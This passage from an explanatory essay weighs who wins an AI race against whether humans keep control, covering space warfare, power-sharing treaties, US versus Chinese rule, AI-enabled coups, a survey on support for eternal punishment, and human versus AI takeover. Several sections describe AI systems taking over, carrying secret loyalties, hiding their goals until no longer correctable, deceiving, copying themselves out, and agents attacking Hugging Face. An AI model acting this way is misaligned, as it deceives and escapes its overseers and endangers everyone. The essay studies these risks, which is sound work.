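- Invasion ships would have to slow down, which would make them visible for thousands of years. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's further point that they would have to carry their braking fuel all the way.

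Millidge says in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that he is not a physicist and could be wrong on specific points. His conclusion applies only to mature civilisations that have spread out and prepared. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* offers a rough guess that a defended star system could hold off an attacker with five times the resources, and perhaps 20 times, but suggests that an attacker would have the advantage in the first 20 years or so after settlers arrive.

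Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, which supports the idea that early decisions could have permanent effects. But the same advantage would protect a settlement that rebelled, so if Andromeda abandoned the winner's goals, the winner would find it as hard to conquer as an alien invader would. *Space settlement and the time of perils* similarly observes that distance would probably rule out a common government but would also make war pointless. The winner's best hope would be to have loyal machines in every settlement from the start, able to stop a rebellion before it built any defences, but this again depends on the machines staying aligned.

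Other civilisations might also take part of the lightcone. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that aliens from any of about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. None seem to have done so, which suggests that advanced civilisations are rare nearby, although some could be hiding. MacAskill thinks there is roughly an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth disappeared. If he is right, a human winner might well meet alien civilisations, and neither side could take much from the other if defenders have the advantage.

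Control of the lightcone is therefore the least supported of the three claims. A single winner could plausibly decide what the first probes carried, and so influence what happens in billions of galaxies, but it could not rule them in any ordinary sense.

### Sharing power, and promising to

A winner might not want to keep everything. If it gave away 99% of the 4.1 billion galaxies, it would still have 41 million, more than enough for anyone who wanted wealth, safety or fame. Only a ruler with unlimited goals, such as creating as many happy lives as possible, would sacrifice much by sharing. Sharing could also bring benefits, because people with different moral views can give up things that matter less to them in exchange for things that matter more. Some leaders have given up power they might have kept. George Washington resigned his command after winning the American War of Independence,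 and later left the presidency after two terms.

MacAskill agrees that a dictator might step down or think hard about what is right, but he gives reasons to expect neither. People who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. If AI made it possible to live indefinitely, a dictator would also gain much more by staying in power. Even well-meaning rulers would have a reason to stay, since a fascist might replace them, and a fascist ruler could reason the same way about liberals.

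This makes a developer's promise to share hard to believe if it is made before winning. The developer needs others' cooperation during the race but not afterwards. OpenAI's promise to step aside for a careful rival faded within eight years, before it had gained a decisive advantage.

Suppose a country has a 30% chance of winning the race and expects to get nothing if it loses, and the leader offers it half the future in return for stopping. Leaving aside the danger from the AI itself, the country should accept only if it thinks the leader is more than 60% likely to keep its word. A smaller share would require more trust, and a share of less than 30% would be too little even with a perfect guarantee.

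AI might eventually provide such a guarantee. MacAskill describes treaties in which two countries align all their military and police AIs with the agreed terms, so that neither government could later order its forces to break them. Each side would have to inspect the other's systems and read their goals from their weights. He thinks this is possible in principle, but nobody can yet do it reliably. The terms could promise each country a share of space, or require the leader to hold elections.

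The timing would be crucial, because while the two sides are still closely matched, each can refuse to sign until it has inspected the other's machines, but after one has won, the other can only ask for an inspection. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast applied similar reasoning to humanity as a whole, which will one day be too scattered to coordinate. If any rules should bind all our descendants, people would have to agree on them while they still live on or near one planet.

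## How much depends on who wins and how much on alignment

If control of the future can last, it matters what the winner would do with it. Advocates of racing usually assume that the future would be far better under the right winner than under the wrong one. Many of their critics think that which humans win matters much less than whether humans stay in control at all.

Most people who discuss this compare a future led by the United States with one led by the CCP, China's ruling party. The comparison is slightly artificial because, going by the leads of the past few years, a measure such as chip controls would probably affect whether China gets AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after, not which of the two countries gets it. Comparing two whole futures makes sense only if a gap like that is decisive.

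### The case that the difference is large

A surprisingly strong version of this case concedes a good deal to China. Someone who counts only the welfare of trillions of future people may find that the familiar complaints about the CCP matter less than expected. Its persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans is terrible. But if the party settled space, few people there might suffer that persecution, because it would have forcibly assimilated minorities or left them out, and nearly everyone would be culturally Han Chinese. Central planning also has a bad record, but a superintelligent planner could presumably avoid another Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that led to a famine and killed tens of millions. Ordinary life in such a future could be comfortable.

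The loss would be in moral progress. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to take the interests of peasants, women and ethnic minorities more seriously, and to some extent those of animals. Later changes might matter even more. Most future minds may be digital, for example, and nobody yet knows what people would owe them. A society in which people can argue about such questions has a better chance of answering them well than one in which a ruling party decides them. The concern is with China's institutions rather than its culture, since Taiwan shares much of the same cultural heritage and is a liberal democracy. The United States isn't a model of moral progress either, because Americans run factory farms on an enormous scale.

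How much a society loses by getting stuck depends on how rare the best futures are. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value, unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best ones. People might still reach a great future by aiming for it, just as engineers build aircraft even though hardly any way of shaping metal produces one. To do so, a society has to be able to look for the best future and change course when it finds a better one.

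Suppose that an open society has a 20% chance of reaching a near-perfect future, worth 1, and otherwise ends up with a pleasant one worth 0.01. A closed society always gets the pleasant one. The open society's future is then worth 0.208 on average (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.01), about 21 times as much as the closed society's. These numbers are invented, but they show how a comfortable Chinese-led future could still count as an enormous loss.

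A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one need not be barren, since it might be our own world with all its harm and pain removed. Anyone who would be delighted with that world, and feels no duty to fill the universe with as much value as possible, would regard the closed society as a success. People who make the same predictions about Chinese rule can therefore disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe.

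### The case that it is small, or could go either way

People in both countries want health, friendship, love and fun, and any winner with the resources of a whole planet could provide these to everyone while giving up little. A secure regime might also become gentler. Governments police speech largely because they fear it will lead to revolt. If everybody knew a revolt could not succeed, a dictator could safely let people complain, and small drones could stop the few who turned violent.

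History gives little support to the hope that an authoritarian regime would tolerate dissent once its power was secure, because such regimes have rarely relaxed much even when firmly in power. Freedom of speech is also worth less when speech can never change anything. And a regime that tolerated dissent but never acted on it would still miss out on moral progress, so the argument better supports the claim that life under it could be pleasant than the claim that little would be lost.

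It is also unclear whether China or the United States would share the wealth from AI more fairly. Some people expect more from China because its ruling party calls itself socialist, and Xi Jinping has campaigned for "common prosperity" and against extreme poverty. But he also opposes what he calls "welfarism", which he thinks makes people lazy, and his government has preferred to support industry rather than give money to consumers. The United States has tolerated great inequality for decades. Its voters could demand something different if AI took their jobs, but that would help them only if their votes still counted.

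Democracies have a better historical record on political violence than other regimes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay with original data, classifies deaths from mass violence since 1800 by the type of regime responsible. Totalitarian regimes account for 60%, authoritarian regimes for 30% and democracies for less than 3%. A Chinese-Indonesian sociologist who commented on the essay objected that liberal states have sponsored atrocities too. In 1965–66, anti-communists in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement and intelligence from Western powers. A co-author accepted that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but replied that it had to hide such operations from its own public, and that courts, elections and a free press give democracies ways to correct themselves.

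That is a good reason to prefer a democracy as the winner. It also means much of the advantage disappears if those institutions don't survive the arrival of superintelligence.

### An American winner might not be a democracy

Amodei ranks democratic governments and AI companies among the dangerous actors, though below the CCP. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-enabled coups* how a handful of people might seize power in a country that had been free until then. Like Amodei, they fear that AI could make willing soldiers and officials unnecessary. It could help plotters in three general ways:

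- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person and ignore the law.
- Developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which would remain hidden while the army and the government adopted them.
- A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons design while everyone else made do with much weaker systems.

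The plotters could then stage a military coup, remove the legal limits on an office they already held, or build up forces of their own. Any of these could happen in a country that did not look autocratic beforehand. The leading American companies are an obvious place for the second and third to happen, because their staff train the systems and are the first to use them.

A democracy could also fade without anyone plotting against it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought, it weakens people's control over their institutions, including through voting and consumer choice. A government that no longer needs its citizens to work or fight has less reason to listen to them. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that even if AI were aligned to particular people or groups, civilisation might drift towards outcomes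 nobody wants, probably "growth for growth's sake".

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests slowing autocracies down with export controls and better security, and perhaps speeding democracies up by removing unnecessary regulation. But it also argues for preventing any single country from dominating the world, because even a democracy that did so could become autocratic.

These dangers reduce the value of an American victory. Suppose that a democratic future is worth 1 and an autocratic one 0.3, whichever country it comes from. If an American victory were certain to preserve democracy, it would be worth 0.7 more than a Chinese one. If it had only a 60% chance of doing so, it would be worth 0.72 on average, and the gap would fall to 0.42. If the United States won through a secret crash programme that lowered this chance to 40%, the gap would be 0.28, less than half of what it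 would be if democracy were certain to survive.

### Cruel winners and the survey on eternal punishment

Every human winner considered so far would produce a future worth having. A cruel winner might produce one in which suffering outweighs everything good, which would be worse than an empty universe.

A future could be worse than nothing even if only a small share of its resources went to torture. Suppose a ruler spends 99% of all resources on happy lives and 1% on tormenting enemies. If the torment is so intense that each unit of resources spent on it does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness does good, the total is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. People disagree about how to weigh agony against happiness, and anyone who weighs them equally would still call this a very good future. But a superintelligence could inflict torment with few resources, and the torment could continue for as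 long as the regime did.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out whether anyone might want this. It analysed the answers of only 1,084, excluding people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible age or badly contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve unbearable pain forever.

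One of the three statements participants rated was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers' strict measure counts only people who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. About 16 to 19% of Chinese participants met this measure, depending on the statement, compared with about 10 to 14% of Americans. For the statement about hell, the figure was 11 to 14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

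The difference between China and the United States is weak evidence. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly, each country would have about 180, and a gap of six percentage points would have a margin of error of about seven. The researchers also recruited Americans and Britons through one online service and everyone else through another. Of the Americans in the sample, 39% were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of a second American group recruited through the other service. The second figure is much closer to the national one, and a more typical American sample might have answered differently.

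Many answers were also inconsistent. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% also said that at least 1% of people deserve it. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants had passed the checks. The researchers suspect that some people read quickly and were just registering their disapproval of evil. But a stricter selection of 748 participants gave similar results, with slightly less support for punishment.

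Normally a careless answer like this does no harm, because anyone who wanted to build a hell would have to do a lot of work and persuade many others to help. The researchers point out that a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that barrier, because its owner would only have to answer when it asked what they wanted.

A country's rulers aren't a random sample of its people, so we can't use the survey to predict how cruel a Chinese or American winner would be. It is more useful as a warning about individuals, since some people in every country surveyed said they wanted endless torment for others. Support for creating hell also correlated with sadism (0.25) and with agreement that some sources are always right and nobody should ever doubt them (0.32).

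In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one co-author argues that the worst risks come more from fanatics and malevolent people than from "pure conquerors". A conqueror who only wants power has no reason to make anyone suffer forever and can strike bargains. By that standard, a party that mainly wants to stay in office is less frightening than a small group of true believers with a stolen model. The essay mentions both religious and political fanatics. According to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed that humans build a hell, and most believers would probably find the idea blasphemous. The essay is more concerned about people who misread their own scriptures, and about governments that would create a hell for "traitors".

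Winning the race might not remove this danger either. If several powers survive, fanatics could end up with a small share of the reachable universe, and the essay argues that even 1% could hold an astronomical amount of suffering. It also cautions against trying to disempower fanatics at any cost, because that attitude could itself start a war.

### The view that losing control costs nearly everything

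People who put alignment first usually value a future under uncontrolled superintelligence at about zero. One reason is that such an AI might kill everyone, but *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that even a takeover that spared humanity would leave people powerless and would probably lead to far worse use of the rest of the universe.

This view owes much to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is "fragile". He argues that if an AI's goals left out just one important part of what people care about, the future could be almost worthless. For example, an AI that understood pleasure but not boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Most people would object to that world even though everyone in it felt wonderful.

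If value is so fragile that a slightly wrong goal, pursued with the resources of the whole universe, would lead to a nearly worthless future, then human winners should worry us too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this argument in *An even deeper atheism*. Other humans' goals also differ slightly from one's own. The difference is certainly smaller than with an AI that has learned some unrelated goal, because other humans share our need for company and our dislike of boredom. But someone who thinks small differences are enough to ruin the future can't also assume that any human ruler would be acceptable.

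The fragility of value supports the critics' claim that losing control of AI would be a disaster, but it also supports the racers' claim that it matters enormously who wins. A critic who argues that China and the United States would produce similar futures has to explain why differences between human values would matter so much less than differences between human values and an AI's.

### The view that tyranny could be worse

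Tom Davidson (2025) takes nearly the opposite position in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, written for Forethought. He considers AI takeover a serious danger but leans towards thinking that a takeover by a person would be worse. He argues that people fall well short of their own moral standards, partly because evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, but AI developers try to reward only good behaviour. Developers can also watch an AI's actions far more closely than parents or the police can watch a human's.

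The relevant comparison is between a person who would seize the world and an AI that would, and both are probably worse than average. Davidson, like MacAskill, expects a human usurper to be unusually ruthless and perhaps sadistic. If an AI seized power, its developers would have failed to make it obedient, but he thinks they might have had more success in giving it decent values, in which case it could still create a good future. He also expects a superintelligent AI to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human ruler, unless the ruler followed an AI's advice.

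Davidson grants several points in favor of a human dictator over a misaligned AI. A dictator with no rivals and unlimited wealth has little practical reason to hurt anyone. We know roughly what humans like, whereas an AI could end up with almost any goal. Developers increasingly train AI on tasks that a computer can score, which reward speed and productivity instead of kindness. An AI with the resulting drives might fill the universe with something efficient but worthless.

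Many readers on LessWrong, where *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* also appeared, thought these concessions were enough to reverse its conclusion. They pointed out that training often gives AI systems goals that nobody intended, and that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. While people survive, a better regime remains possible, though that is less comforting if the dictator's rule is permanent.

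Another reader argued that dictators can have dreadful plans for the people around them but seldom care what happens in other galaxies. On this view, a tyrant's capital might be horrible while most of the universe was pretty good. Someone replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would send probes to every reachable galaxy and hoard the matter. A ruler might not even need human company if AI companions were funnier and more loyal.

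The most serious objection to Davidson is that good behaviour in training doesn't show what goals an AI has. A clever AI with quite different goals would behave as well as a kind one for as long as people could still correct it, so developers who reward good behaviour will reward both. Davidson was writing in January 2025, when most people knew AI as a polite chatbot. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the following year also came from a company that trains its models to be helpful and harmless. Their attack makes politeness in conversation a poor guide to what an AI would do with a whole universe, though it doesn't reveal what that would be.

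An AI takeover therefore still looks worse on average than rule by a typical human winner. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst possible futures may come from people, because an AI with strange goals has no particular reason to make anyone suffer, while a fanatic with an obedient AI might. Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on how likely the fanatic is to win.

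### What the two questions are worth

The next table puts rough numbers on these views. Victory by our side is worth 1 in every row, and the other values are invented. The "Changing the winner" column shows what we gain if our side wins instead of the rival. The last two columns show the gain from keeping control of an AI that would otherwise have escaped, first when our side built it and then when the rival did.

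| View | Rival's future | AI takeover | Changing the winner | Keeping control of our AI | Keeping control of the rival's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People mostly want the same things | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The rival misses most possible value | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| The rival is cruel | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| An AI takeover is milder than tyranny | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

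In the first row, keeping control of our own AI is worth five times as much as changing the winner. In the second row, the two are worth almost the same, and in the last two, changing the winner is worth more.

The final column is the hardest to reconcile with the view that alignment research is good for everybody. If the rival is cruel, or if an AI takeover is milder than tyranny, helping the rival control its AI makes the future worse. Tegmark argues that a company with a secret plan for control would share it with a rival that was about to beat it. His argument assumes the first or second row. A government that believed the third row would keep its alignment methods secret, and might even prefer its rival's project to fail dangerously.

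That policy would be reckless unless the government was very sure it had judged the rival correctly. It also would not protect against a cruel winner at home. For the United States and China, the first two rows seem more plausible than the third, since neither government shows any sign of wanting endless suffering for its own sake. Both countries would then gain if each could control whatever it built, although in the second row the United States would gain very little from China's success in doing so.

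### Whether the winner's identity changes the chance of alignment

Who leads may also affect whether anyone stays in control of the AI, although the table treats the winner and the fate of the AI as separate questions. One argument for an American lead is that the United States has many more people working on how to align superintelligence. It also has journalists, courts and independent organisations that can expose a reckless developer, while the Chinese state controls the media and suppressed information about the origins of COVID-19. Because American companies are ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, which would leave both sides with little time for safety work.

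The contrast is real, but people sometimes exaggerate it. In May 2024, Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models and named 11 important research groups. If the Chinese state took central control of its developers, they might compete less with one another than American companies do. Leading laboratories in both countries keep much of their work secret.

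Another argument is that the CCP might be quicker than Washington to stop a dangerous AI because it is so intent on keeping power. The party tries to prevent any organisation from growing strong enough to challenge it, and it could see a data centre full of minds cleverer than its own officials as that kind of threat. It would not have to care about humanity to shut the data centre down. On this argument, a more cynical view of the party gives one more reason to expect it to resist a rogue AI.

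There is some evidence that Beijing will put other goals ahead of speed. It turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted its ban on selling them, because it wanted China to develop its own. The government has also publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers want to replace them with AI, which makes AI less profitable to adopt. But these decisions concern industrial policy and jobs, and neither shows that the party would recognise a loss of control over AI or give up a powerful system to prevent one. A government that refuses foreign chips may want advanced AI as much as one that buys them, but expect a longer contest.

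The party would also have to find out in time. Officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl. An American engineer who discovers a dangerous model can go to the press, but a Chinese engineer would have to report it privately to someone who might not want to hear it. A sufficiently capable AI might hide its intentions from both governments until it was too late to stop it.

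The same desire for power could lead the party to trust AI too much. An AI that watched citizens, tested the loyalty of officials and commanded the police would be very useful to a nervous dictator, and it would never side with protesters. But a misaligned AI that already held those jobs would need to do very little to take over. This is the best reply to the argument because it accepts the party's motive. A party that fears rivals has reason to stop an AI that looks disobedient, but also to give more power to one that looks loyal.

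The evidence so far doesn't support another worry some people have, that Chinese developers make their models better liars by training them to censor political topics. In one comparison of open models, GLM-5 from China's Z.ai had a deception rate of 14.5%, while two models from OpenAI had rates of about 47% and 59%. Every developer trains its models to avoid certain answers, so training a model to censor may be less unusual than the politics behind it.

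American caution is no easier to predict. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that a private company can act before any government tells it to, but Trump ruled out slowing the country down. American voters can remove a government that ignores the danger, but a model may escape before the next election. Neither system has yet shown that it would stop a project that seemed to be winning.

The link between bad winners and losing control of AI is clearer for coups. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take that power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI with weapons and command, and could hardly ask many people to supervise it. An attempted coup would therefore raise the chance of an AI takeover as well as a dictatorship. If the plotter stayed in charge afterwards, that would be some evidence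 the AI was obedient.

Weak security has a similar double effect. If thieves can steal the leader's model, the winner is more likely to be someone willing to steal it, and one reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* expected the typical result to be worse than an AI takeover. Better protection for model weights would keep thieves out and make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself elsewhere. Inspecting models for secret loyalties could also reveal unintended goals. A developer that skips these precautions to finish sooner makes both a bad human winner and a loss of control more likely.
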